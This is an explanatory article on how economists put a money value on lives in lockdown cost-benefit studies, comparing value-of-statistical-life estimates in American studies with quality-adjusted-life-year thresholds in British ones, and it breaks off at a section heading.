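# How Pandemic Cost-Benefit Models Priced Human Lives, and What AI Systems That Advise Governments Inherit

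## How cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on saving lives

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's good and bad effects in money and compares the totals. Governments have used it for decades to judge rules on road safety, air pollution and drinking water. In 2020 and 2021 economists applied it to lockdowns, the orders that closed schools and businesses and kept people at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. By July 2021 there was "a huge number of these analyses", according to Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher who specialises in valuing health risks, in *Weighing the benefits and costs of COVID-19 restrictions* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021).

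American studies that used the value of a statistical life found lockdown worth trillions of dollars, while British studies that used quality-adjusted life years found a large net loss. The studies covered different countries and made different estimates of lockdown's good and bad effects. They also put very different sums on a prevented death, and that difference alone can turn a gain into a loss.

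Cost-benefit analysis values a benefit at what the people who receive it would pay for it. A policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in its guide, *Mortality Risk Valuation*, that the winners from such a policy could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require them to do so, and it ignores who wins and who loses, so the agency treats the result as one of several inputs to a decision. Lower risks of death tend to make up most of the benefits. Across 115 major US federal regulations, they accounted for 70% of the total, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, a 2025 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

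### The value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up for a benefit without ending up worse off. Where lives are at stake, the benefit is usually a small cut in the risk of dying. In EPA's example, a policy lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and on average they would pay $100 each for it. One fewer of them should then die that year. Together they would pay $10 million, and that total is the value of a statistical life (VSL):

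VSL = willingness to pay ÷ cut in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody can know which of the 100,000 would have died. The $10 million figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, which for EPA's regulations means risks of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. It doesn't show what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Most people could not raise $10 million, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die. A pandemic can expose an old person to a risk much higher than 1 in 1,000 a year, and a rate measured on small risks is less reliable there.

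The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He contrasted a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas with a hospital system that will decline without a new sales tax. He expected many strangers to send money for the girl, but few to give money to avoid a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths. Schelling proposed asking what people would pay to lower their own risks, rather than trying to put a value on the girl's life.

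The problem of putting a value on lives is older than the term "value of statistical life" (VSL). *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces it to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force asked in 1949 to design a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage on a fixed budget. They gave aircrews' lives a weight of zero because they saw no way to quantify them. The winning plan used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many as decoys, and accepted heavy losses. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began working on the values that the model had left out.

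That episode illustrates the main argument for putting a price on risks to life. A government that builds one road barrier and rejects another has traded lives against money even if nobody wrote the figure down, and the OECD warns that such unstated values can vary a great deal from case to case. An explicit figure at least lets people compare decisions and object to them. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped bring the VSL into American regulation, adds that people consider health in a budget debate only if it is expressed in the same units as everything else.

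Critics reply that this takes the economists' framework for granted. The sociologist Marion Fourcade, whose argument Banzhaf discusses, holds that economists are one of many parties to a dispute about social values, and that the public may reject pricing altogether as demeaning. Another objection is to valuing small risks instead of lives. Particular people will die under a weaker safety rule, even though no one can name them beforehand, and if small risks are priced at less than their share of a whole life, policy will be biased against health. Banzhaf thinks the VSL falls between what economists can measure, which is the value of reducing a risk, and what policy-makers want to know, which is the value of saving lives. The name blurs the two, and British and Canadian officials often prefer "value of a prevented fatality", while EPA has proposed to speak of the value of mortality risk.

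The dispute reopened in January 2026, when EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said its old figures implied more certainty than the evidence warranted. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Viscusi told Newsday that a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". EPA has a point about false precision, since the official ranges are wide. But a benefit without a dollar value adds nothing to a total in dollars, while the costs still count in full, which was RAND's mistake with the aircrews.

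### How economists measure willingness to pay

One method uses wages. If a job carries an extra yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise identical safer job, the choice to take it implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Real jobs also differ in other ways, so researchers use statistical models to remove the effects of education, experience, location and other factors. The estimate can depend heavily on the model. An Australian study that the OECD describes produced VSLs of 9.7 million and 34.9 million Australian dollars for the same workers under different model specifications.

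Wage studies also cover only people of working age and mostly sudden accidents, and workers may misjudge the dangers they face. Bargaining power also affects the results. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, points out that union members receive much larger premiums for risk than other workers. It argues that choosing between the union figure and the lower one for the official VSL is a value judgement, hidden in the details of a regression.

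Surveys can reach retired people and ask about disease. A questionnaire might describe a city of 10,000 people where a new rule would prevent one early death a year, and ask for the most the respondent would pay for it. Or it might ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost that varies between respondents. Because nobody has to hand over the money, researchers check whether the answers make sense. For example, someone who would pay a given sum for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 should pay nearly three times as much for a reduction of 3 in 10,000. A survey in Kuwait that applied such checks still produced a VSL of $18 million to $32 million, which the researchers attributed mainly to high incomes. The OECD notes that another survey, in China, produced a VSL 25 times higher when researchers repeated it eleven years later. Income growth alone explains that increase only if willingness to pay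 rises unusually fast with income.

Single studies are therefore a poor basis for policy, and official bodies pool many of them. The OECD gathered more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries and based its recommendations on the roughly 2,400 that date from 2009 or later. It found no significant difference overall between estimates from surveys and estimates from observed behaviour. Its base values, in 2022 US dollars, are $7.1 million for its member countries, $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union. After adjustment for inflation and income growth, the values in its previous report, from 2012, come to $4.6 million for members and $5.1 million for the EU. The new values are more than 50% higher, largely because the studies and statistical methods behind them have changed.

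American agencies use even higher values. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central estimate of $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million and a value of $11.6 million for 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

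| Body | Value of a statistical life | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, member countries | $7.1 million | 2022 |
| OECD, United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD, European Union | $8.4 million | 2022 |
| HHS, from Kearsley | $14.1 million | 2025 |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| EPA, before updating to the year of analysis | $7.4 million | 2006 |

Inflation explains only part of the gap between the OECD's figure for the United States and those of US agencies. The Department of Transportation's value for 2022 is $12.5 million, while the OECD's for the same year is $8.5 million, so most of the gap must come from which studies each body chooses and how it combines them. EPA's figure is based on the oldest evidence, 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991, as Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024) point out in *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*.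 EPA (2024) concedes in its guidelines that the data are old and may reflect outdated preferences.

All three agencies apply one value to adults of every age. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, adopted guidance that doubled the value for children. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, stating in a Federal Register (2026) notice that the evidence was insufficient.

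### Quality-adjusted life years and the cost-effectiveness threshold

Health services more often count years of life than deaths. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a health score on which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. A drug that gives a patient four more years at a score of 0.75 yields 4 × 0.75 = 3 QALYs. A hip operation that raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years also yields 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs, even though it does not lengthen life. Health services can therefore use QALYs to compare very different treatments.

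To decide what to buy, the service also needs a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally pay for one extra QALY. If the drug costs £90,000 more than current care, each extra QALY costs £30,000, a figure called the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER). In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares the ICER with a range that was £20,000 to £30,000 for about two decades and is now £25,000 to £35,000. The government's decision to raise the range became public on 1 December 2025 and took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*, a study by the consultancy Maple Health Group.

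The new range applies only to medicines and technologies that go through a NICE technology appraisal, and NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, on the grounds that such drugs are hard to develop and to test on so few patients. The money value of a year in full health therefore varies tenfold within one health service, depending on the disease.

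A VSL is based on what individuals would give up out of their own incomes, while a threshold is a rule for spending a limited public budget, in which money spent on one patient's drug is not available for other patients. NICE could not change the threshold without a direction from the health secretary, and it says that decisions about overall spending belong to the elected government. A critic writing as occamresearch, in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, attributes the rise in the threshold to a trade deal that spares British drug exports from American tariffs, and complains that the rise was not based on any review of what other patients would lose.

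Officials can also derive a value per QALY from the VSL, and the result is far higher. HHS takes a 40-year-old, who can expect 40.7 more years of life, or 33.6 QALYs after allowing for average health. It discounts the later years, divides the VSL by the discounted total and gets $726,000 per QALY, roughly fifteen times the top of NICE's standard range. The figures differ because HHS's is based on private willingness to pay, while NICE's is a limit on public spending. An economist who switches from the HHS figure to NICE's reduces the measured benefit of saving lives accordingly.

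### The value of a life-year

The same division without the health scores gives the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which is a VSL spread over the remaining years of life:

VSLY = VSL ÷ discounted remaining years

Discounting gives a year of life less weight the further in the future it is. At a rate of 3%, a year that begins ten years from now counts for about three-quarters as much as a year now. Kearsley also allows for the chance of dying before each year arrives, and on that basis the 40-year-old's 40.7 years fall to 23.1. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives a VSLY of about $611,000.

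The VSLY depends heavily on the discount rate. At 7%, the remaining years shrink to 13.7 and the VSLY rises to $1.03 million, because the same VSL is divided among fewer years. With no discounting, it would be about $346,000. The highest of the three figures is about three times the lowest, although all three are based on the same evidence about what people pay for safety.

Counting life-years instead of deaths changes which policies look best. A single VSL values every prevented death at $14.1 million, while a constant VSLY values preventing the death of someone with ten discounted years left at $6.1 million, so a policy that mainly protects the old loses more than half its measured benefit. The OECD warns that the two measures can lead to conflicting recommendations when a policy mostly affects the very young or the very old, as COVID-19 policy did. Under US federal guidance from 2003,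 agencies should not vary the VSL by age but should consider also reporting results in life-years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

### The general formula for a lockdown

Nearly all the pandemic studies fit one formula, though their authors fill it in differently:

Net benefit = Σₐ (Dₐ × Vₐ) − C

Here *a* stands for an age group, Dₐ for the deaths that lockdown prevents in that group, Vₐ for the money value of each such death, and C for the costs of lockdown. The symbol Σ means that the analyst adds up the products for all age groups.

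The number of deaths avoided, D, is a factual estimate. It is the difference between the deaths that occurred and the deaths that would have occurred without the policy, and it is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the second number. Better data on the virus and on people's behaviour would narrow the disagreement about D, at least once analysts agree on which alternative to lockdown to compare.

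The value per death is largely a value choice, meaning an input or rule that facts alone cannot settle because it depends on a judgment about what matters and how much. It draws on facts, such as what Australian workers earn for dangerous work and how people answer surveys. But those facts cannot determine whether a government should value deaths by willingness to pay or by a health service's threshold, or whether the value should be the same for every age group or shrink with the years a person has left.

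Estimating costs involves both facts and value choices. Lost output is a factual estimate, but it has to be measured against what would have happened without restrictions, since people stay away from restaurants in an epidemic even when the law lets them go. Whether to include a lost term of school, months of loneliness or the loss of liberty in C, and at what price, is a value choice. Adding and subtracting dollar amounts without weighting them by income is also a value choice, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

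An invented case shows how much hangs on V. Suppose a lockdown costs $400 billion and prevents 100,000 deaths, all among people with ten discounted years of life left, or eight QALYs. The three methods give these results, with $50,000 per QALY standing in for a threshold slightly above NICE's standard range:

| Method | Value per death avoided | Total benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $14.1 million | $14.1 million | $1,410 billion | +$1,010 billion |
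| VSLY of $611,000 | $6.1 million | $611 billion | +$211 billion |
| Threshold of $50,000 per QALY | $0.4 million | $40 billion | −$360 billion |

Every row uses the same epidemiology and economic damage. Economists call the value of an input at which the verdict changes its switching value. Here it is $4 million per death, which is the cost divided by the number of deaths avoided. Under the formula, anyone who values preventing each death at more than that should favour this lockdown, and anyone who values it at less should oppose it.

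## American studies that valued lockdown by the value of a statistical life

In March 2020 the economists Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam, of the University of Chicago, estimated the benefit of social distancing in the United States at $7.9 trillion, or about $60,000 per household. Linda Thunström, Stephen Newbold and three other economists, using forecasts available by 3 April, subtracted the economic damage and still found a net gain of $5.2 trillion. Both teams used the value of a statistical life (VSL), but Thunström's team used an average value per death more than twice as high as Greenstone and Nigam's. With the lower value, its net gain would become a loss.

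### Greenstone and Nigam: the benefits alone

Greenstone called the method "kind of an accounting exercise" in a podcast from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The method starts from an epidemic simulation that Imperial College London published in mid-March 2020. With no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, the simulation produced about 2.2 million American deaths. Greenstone and Nigam compared that scenario with three to four months of moderate distancing from late March, and found that distancing would prevent 1.7 million deaths by 1 October. About 630,000 of those deaths would have occurred because intensive care units had run out of room.

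They then multiplied the deaths avoided in each age group by the US government's VSL, adjusted for the years of life people of that age have left. Greenstone described this as "a little adjustment", but it lowered the average value to about $4.5 million per death. A flat $10 million, the round figure many American economists were using in 2020, would have given a total of $17 trillion. Whether an older person's death should count for less is disputed. Even after the adjustment, people aged 50 or over receive about 90% of the benefit.

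The $7.9 trillion figure does not include the costs of distancing. Greenstone said that he and Nigam had left them out "intentionally", to deal with one large question at a time. He also said that the benefits were so large that there was no need yet for finely tuned trade-offs, but their calculation doesn't establish that. It shows only that, on these values, distancing is worthwhile if it costs less than $7.9 trillion. Thunström and her colleagues put the cost at $7.2 trillion, which is close to that limit.

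### Thunström and colleagues: benefits minus lost output

Thunström's team ran its own simulation of the epidemic using the standard SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and tracks the number in each group from day to day. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and stay infectious for 6.5 days. They also assumed that distancing would cut contacts by 38%, a figure they took from a study of Australia's response to the 1918 influenza.

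The team assumed that the health system could cope with 36 million infected people at once, half the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic. They set the death rate at 0.5% for cases up to that limit and 1.5% for cases above it. The model projected 287 million infections without distancing and 188 million with it. Fewer infections and less crowded hospitals reduced projected deaths by 1.24 million, a benefit of $12.4 trillion at $10 million per life.

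For the costs, they compared two paths for the economy over 30 years. With distancing, output would fall by 6.2% in 2020 and then partly recover, as the bank Goldman Sachs forecast on 31 March. Without distancing it would still fall, by an assumed 2%, because mass illness and death also keep people from work. Measured against an economy with no pandemic, and discounted at 3% a year, the losses came to $13.7 trillion with distancing and $6.5 trillion without. The difference is the cost of the policy:

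Net benefit = (1.24 million × $10 million) − $7.2 trillion = $5.2 trillion

A low discount rate makes distancing look worse here, because every prevented death falls in the first year while the gap in output never quite closes. A longer horizon therefore adds costs but no benefits. In climate policy, a low rate usually has the opposite effect, because the costs come early and the benefits late.

The team also calculated how far each assumption could change before the costs of distancing exceeded its benefits. This would happen if distancing cut contacts by less than 19.6%, or if output fell by more than 8.5% in 2020. The margin on output was thin, given that Goldman Sachs had revised its forecast from a fall of 3.8% to one of 6.2% in eleven days that spring. The net gain from distancing shrank to $2.1 trillion if the economy recovered faster without distancing than the team assumed, and grew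 to $7.8 trillion if it recovered more slowly.

The switching value for the VSL was $5.85 million. Thunström and her colleagues pointed out that Greenstone and Nigam's average of about $4.5 million is below it. Applied to the 1.24 million deaths in their own study, that average yields a benefit of $5.6 trillion and a net loss of $1.6 trillion. The Department of Transportation's value for 2020, $11.6 million, would raise the net gain to about $7.2 trillion. Both teams came out in favour of distancing, although they used values on opposite sides of $5.85 million.

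In December 2020, Thunström and Newbold wrote in *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?* (Cambridge University Press) that they had not counted lasting illness among people who recovered from the virus, which would add to the benefits. They had also left out the mental strain of isolation and the harm to children's learning, which would add to the costs.

### The problem of large risks

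A VSL of $10 million is estimated from people's choices about yearly death risks of around 1 in 10,000. The 2.2 million deaths in the Imperial College simulation amount to a risk of about 7 in 1,000 for the average American, which is 70 times as large. Multiplying that risk by the VSL gives $70,000 per person, which is more than many people could pay in a country where the median household income is about $60,000 a year.

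The economist Luigi Zingales multiplied 7.2 million deaths by the value of a statistical life and concluded that the country should be willing to forgo up to $65 trillion, just over three years of its output. Econlib's *End the Lockdowns Now*, whose writer had taught the concept in courses on cost-benefit analysis, responds to Zingales and concludes that it "breaks down when we're talking about a million lives".

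How badly it breaks down is a question with a calculable answer, at least in theory. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, went back to the model of choice from which economists derive the VSL. A person there weighs the wellbeing that money buys if she survives the year against whatever her money is worth to her if she dies, for example as a bequest:

VSL = (wellbeing if alive − wellbeing if dead) ÷ expected wellbeing lost by spending one more dollar

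As she buys more safety, she has less left to live on. Survival is then worth a little less to her, and each further dollar is harder to part with. Both effects push the VSL down. Their size depends mostly on the wealth elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it changes when wealth changes by 1%. Most studies measure the elasticity with respect to income instead, and most put it at 1 or lower, though one comparison over time in China implies 3. Hammitt calculated what someone with $60,000 and a starting VSL of $10 million would pay:

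| Cut in this year's risk of death | Payment, elasticity 1 | Implied VSL | Payment, elasticity 3 | Implied VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million | $976 | $9.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million | $8,040 | $8.0 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million | $31,100 | $3.1 million |

The usual value of a statistical life (VSL) is more accurate for large risks than critics suggest. It drops by only 8% to 20% for a risk ten times the normal size, and it falls steeply only when the payment to reduce the risk takes a large share of the person's wealth.

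Hammitt was unsure about the bottom row. American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, and it is hard to imagine one paying $48,600 to remove a risk of 1 in 100. Perhaps people mentally set aside a limited budget for safety and won't exceed it. Or perhaps the model is right and they would spend nearly everything. In one survey, respondents who imagined having a fatal disease valued a better chance of a cure five times as highly as an equal improvement in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

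Thunström's 1.24 million prevented deaths amount to a cut in risk of about 3.8 in 1,000 for the average American. For a cut of that size, Hammitt's formula gives a VSL of roughly $7.4 million at an elasticity of 1 and $5.3 million at an elasticity of 3. The switching value of $5.85 million lies between the two. This check is rough because it spreads the risk evenly across all ages and incomes, but it suggests that a net gain remains on most estimates of the elasticity, though a much smaller one. Some later work includes the correction from the start. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, for example, uses a VSL that declines as the change in risk grows.

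*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) calculated the largest share of one year's consumption that a society should give up to avoid all deaths from the virus, if the aim is the greatest total wellbeing. The share was 41% at an average death rate of 0.81%, and 28% at 0.44%, a rate that a study of antibodies in blood samples had suggested. With a fixed price per death, the share would have risen from 28% to about 52% between the lower and higher death rates, so these results already assume that the amount worth giving up per death avoided falls as the death rate rises. The 41% and 28% figures are upper limits, because a lockdown that prevents only some of the deaths is worth less.

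But Greenstone thought $7.9 trillion was probably too low, because the VSL was meant for very small changes in risk and people might pay more to avoid a big one. Colmer (2020), in *What is the meaning of (statistical) life?*, likewise judged that the published estimates probably understated the benefits. He questioned how useful conventional valuation could be in such a crisis, because the size of the shortfall was so uncertain.

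Part of this disagreement disappears once the question is precise. People will pay more in total for a large cut in risk than for a small one, but in Hammitt's model they pay less per unit of risk. The result is very different if people are asked to accept a risk instead of paying to remove it. With an elasticity of 1, a person who would pay $48,600 to remove a risk of 1 in 100 would demand about $260,000 to take on an additional risk of the same size, which implies a VSL of $26 million. Asking what people would pay for protection treats exposure to the virus as the normal state of affairs, while asking what compensation they would need treats safety as something they already have a right to. Choosing between these questions is a value judgment that can change the result by a factor of five.

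The problem is smaller for narrower decisions. Letting one class of business reopen, or sending children back to school, may change most people's risk by amounts well within the range that wage studies and surveys cover, in which case the ordinary VSL needs no such adjustment.

### Lost income, dread and ambiguity

A pandemic makes people poorer, and poorer people have less to spend on safety. If the VSL has an income elasticity of 1, a permanent 10% fall in everyone's income would lower it by 10%. But the value of surviving this year lies mostly in the years that follow, so Hammitt expected a short slump to have only a modest effect. Governments can reduce the effect further by borrowing, which spreads the loss over more years. By the same reasoning, good news about a vaccine raises the VSL, because a person who survives the year can then expect a longer and better life.

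Fear raises the VSL because people pay more to avoid dangers they dread or can't control, and the new virus was frightening and poorly understood. The closest precedent is a survey of about 1,500 people in Taiwan at the height of the SARS outbreak in 2003. Researchers asked what they would pay for a hypothetical vaccine, and the answers implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million. Two years earlier, a similar survey in Taiwan had produced $1.5 million to $2.2 million for fatal lung disease and lung cancer. But the SARS estimates have a familiar weakness, because respondents offered more for larger reductions in risk but not proportionally more. The VSL therefore depends on which reduction the interviewer described.

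Ambiguity, meaning that nobody knows the odds, has a less certain effect. In one American experiment, people considered a town where pollution gave residents either a 110 or a 240 in a million chance of nerve disease. They treated this as equivalent to a known risk of 191 in a million, only 9% above the midpoint. The effect was much bigger in a study of people living near a hypothetical rail route for nuclear waste, who wanted about 1.8 times as much compensation when the risk was ambiguous.

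The evidence suggests that people do not pay extra to prevent many deaths at once. A review of 19 studies found that, when the expected number of deaths was the same, respondents nearly always preferred the more catastrophic risk, in which deaths are clustered together.

Hammitt thought that dread and uncertainty might justify at least doubling the VSL, but he considered the evidence weak and conflicting. He also asked whether a value that people state in the middle of an epidemic reflects considered judgment or panic. A survey can't settle that question. Officials respect what citizens want at the time if they use the higher figure, whereas using the pre-epidemic figure means counting on citizens' approval later.

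### Valuing a prevented death by lost production

James Broughel and Michael Kotrous, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, rejected the VSL for this purpose in their working paper *The Benefits of Coronavirus Suppression* (Broughel and Kotrous, 2020). They argued that it suits small risks to people nobody can identify in advance, whereas COVID-19 posed a large risk to easily identified groups. They also held that a life should be valued by what society would pay to extend it, rather than by what that person would pay.

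Their substitute is the value of what someone would still have produced, including unpaid work at home such as cooking and looking after grandchildren, discounted at 5% a year. On this measure, a death between the ages of 25 and 34 costs $1.74 million, one between 65 and 74 costs $305,000, and one at 85 or over costs $138,000. Since nearly 80% of the Americans who had died of COVID-19 were 65 or older, the average was only $321,000. With 930,000 to 1.1 million deaths prevented, and a small allowance for income's effect on health, the mortality benefit came to $299 billion to $361 billion.

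Adding savings on medical care, sick leave and lung damage, and subtracting lost output, gave a range from a net loss of $24 billion to a net gain of $794 billion. The journal version, *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* (Broughel and Kotrous, 2021), used recorded deaths instead of a forecast for the first wave. It raised the value per death to $338,000 and found a net gain of $301 billion to $551 billion.

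The obvious objection is that people are worth more than their output. The method places no value on a retired woman's enjoyment of her life, only on work she does, such as cooking or minding a child. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* accepts lost earnings as a basis for compensating a bereaved family, but points out that the measure leaves out the loss to the person who died. The method can even count a death as a gain if the person would have consumed more than they produced. Broughel and Kotrous concede that this could apply to a small minority of people who are too ill or too old to work. They write that such lives have intrinsic value to family, friends and society, but that the resources these people consume could have been used to reduce other risks of death.

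Broughel and Kotrous mainly reply that the VSL omits more than their own method does. They divide the benefit of a longer life into the enjoyment of living, the income a person consumes, what the person leaves to heirs, and the returns society earns when part of the person's output is invested. The VSL covers the first two and perhaps some of the third. It misses most of the returns to investment, because people care less about the distant future than about the present. They argue that these returns compound without limit and so, in the very long run, outweigh everything else, including the enjoyment of living, which their own method leaves out.

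This reply has a serious gap. It depends on people investing output and reinvesting the returns, but Broughel and Kotrous observe that extending the lives of people over 65 mostly produces consumption, which doesn't compound. Even for younger workers, the argument holds only for a society that would trade any amount of happiness now for enough wealth later, and few people who worry about the cost of lockdowns have asked for that trade.

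Their complaint about consistency is stronger. A VSL includes the pleasure of seeing friends and family, so a study that uses it to value the benefits of lockdown should also put a price on the months when people could not see them. Thunström's team counted only lost output as a cost. For the same reason, Broughel and Kotrous warn against subtracting their own cost estimates from a benefit calculated with the VSL.

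| Study | Deaths prevented | Average value per death | Mortality benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and Nigam | 1.7 million | $4.5 million | $7.9 trillion | not counted |
| Thunström and colleagues | 1.24 million | $10 million | $12.4 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
| Broughel and Kotrous, journal version | 0.94 to 1.04 million | $338,000 | $0.32 to $0.36 trillion | $0.21 to $0.33 trillion |

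Broughel and Kotrous value a death at about a thirtieth of Thunström's figure but still favour lockdown, because their costs are also far lower. They tried to count only the costs that government orders added to those of people's own precautions, over a few months. Counting only prevented deaths as benefits, their switching value, the value per death at which benefits equal costs, is between about $206,000 and $353,000, compared with $5.85 million in Thunström's study. A value per death between $353,000 and $5.85 million would therefore justify lockdown in their study but not in Thunström's.

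As a check, they valued the same deaths by other methods. A VSL of $11.3 million gave $10.6 trillion to $11.9 trillion. Quality-adjusted life years at $50,000 each gave $285 billion to $530 billion, a range that contains their production estimate.

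## British studies that valued lockdown by quality-adjusted life years

While American economists who used the value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly found in favour of lockdown, Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID-19*, opposed continuing Britain's strict restrictions. They valued each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) that lockdown saved at £30,000, then the top of the normal range for National Health Service (NHS) treatments. At that value, the benefit of preventing even 440,000 deaths would have been smaller than their lowest estimate of the economic damage.

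### The calculation

The three explained their method in an article for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. They began with Imperial College's projection that 500,000 people in Britain would die if nobody changed their behaviour. By June 2020 there had been about 60,000 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the average of recent years, so lockdown could have saved 440,000 lives at most. Going by normal life expectancy, the people who died with the virus lost about ten years each. If every one of those years counts as a full QALY, the benefit is:

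440,000 deaths × 10 QALYs × £30,000 = £132 billion

The only cost they counted was lost gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. They left out delayed cancer care, disrupted schooling and any loss of output after 2020. Official forecasters expected GDP in 2020 to be 13% to 14% lower because of the epidemic. Some of that would have happened anyway as people tried to avoid infection, so Miles and his colleagues attributed two-thirds of it to lockdown, or about 9% of GDP:

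9% × £2.2 trillion = £198 billion

The result is a net loss of £66 billion in the case most favourable to lockdown. The paper calls it "wildly unlikely" that nobody would have taken precautions without a stay-at-home order, and therefore concludes that the true number of lives saved was much lower.

Their companion paper in a medical journal, *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives* (Miles, Stedman and Heald, 2020), also tried five QALYs per death, because many victims had been ill already. In English hospitals, 33% of those who died with COVID-19 had diabetes, compared with 5% of the general population, and 31% had previously been admitted with coronary heart disease, compared with 3.5%. For the number of lives saved, the paper used a range from 440,000 down to 20,000. For the cost, it went up to 25% of a year's GDP, spread over three years of slow recovery. These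 are the results at the ends of those ranges:

| Lives saved | QALYs per death | Benefit | Net benefit if lockdown costs 9% of GDP | Net benefit if it costs 25% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 10 | £132 billion | −£66 billion | −£418 billion |
| 440,000 | 5 | £66 billion | −£132 billion | −£484 billion |
| 20,000 | 10 | £6 billion | −£192 billion | −£544 billion |
| 20,000 | 5 | £3 billion | −£195 billion | −£547 billion |

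The companion paper adds about £20,000 per prevented death for avoided NHS hospital care and avoided lasting harm to survivors of intensive care. This raises the highest benefit estimate to £141 billion, but the lowest cost estimate is still 40% higher.

The bottom rows deserve little weight. The authors admitted that they chose the 20,000 figure "rather arbitrarily", and *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, a review of such calculations, criticises them for it. The authors also acknowledged that they were judging the spring lockdown with hindsight, since nobody in March 2020 knew how large the economic costs would be.

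### The value per QALY at which the verdict changes

In the most favourable case, lockdown saves 4.4 million QALYs at a cost of £198 billion, so the switching value is £45,000 per QALY. That is above the NHS figure but below the one the Treasury was telling other departments to use.

The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending and regulation, valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2020. In March 2025 a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, told Parliament that the figure was now £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The health department had already used £70,000 in November 2024, when it valued the benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, as the Regulatory Policy Committee describes in *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). The current edition, HM Treasury's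 *The Green Book 2026* (2026), leaves the number to separate guidance on health.

Applied to 440,000 lives and a cost of £198 billion, the official values give these results:

| Value per QALY | Net benefit at 10 QALYs per death | Net benefit at 5 QALYs per death |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (top of NICE's standard range in 2020) | −£66 billion | −£132 billion |
| £35,000 (top of NICE's standard range since April 2026) | −£44 billion | −£121 billion |
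| £50,000 (NICE's limit for end-of-life treatments in 2020) | +£22 billion | −£88 billion |
| £60,000 (Green Book in 2020) | +£66 billion | −£66 billion |
| £70,000 (Green Book in 2025) | +£110 billion | −£44 billion |

Raising the value of a QALY from £30,000 to £60,000, both official figures from the same year, turns a loss of £66 billion into a gain of the same size. But the gain depends on assumptions about the epidemic that favour lockdown. If each death prevented saves five QALYs instead of ten, the value at which lockdown breaks even doubles to £90,000, and its costs exceed its benefits at every value in the table. Even at ten QALYs per death, lockdown would have to save 330,000 lives to break even at £60,000 per QALY. At £30,000 it would have to save 660,000, more than the number of deaths Imperial College expected.

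Miles and his colleagues wrote that costs would probably still exceed benefits at three times the NHS figure. That holds for nearly all their scenarios, though in the most favourable one the benefit would be £396 billion, twice the cost. The switching value in that scenario is £45,000 per QALY, or £450,000 per death. Another British study, by Robert Rowthorn and a colleague, implies a far higher switching value. A ten-week lockdown was the best choice in their model only if saving a COVID-19 victim was worth more than £10 million, according to the review *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*. A switching value doesn't depend on the price a study puts on a life, so the gap must come from how the two studies modelled the epidemic, the costs and the alternatives to lockdown.

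### The dispute over £30,000

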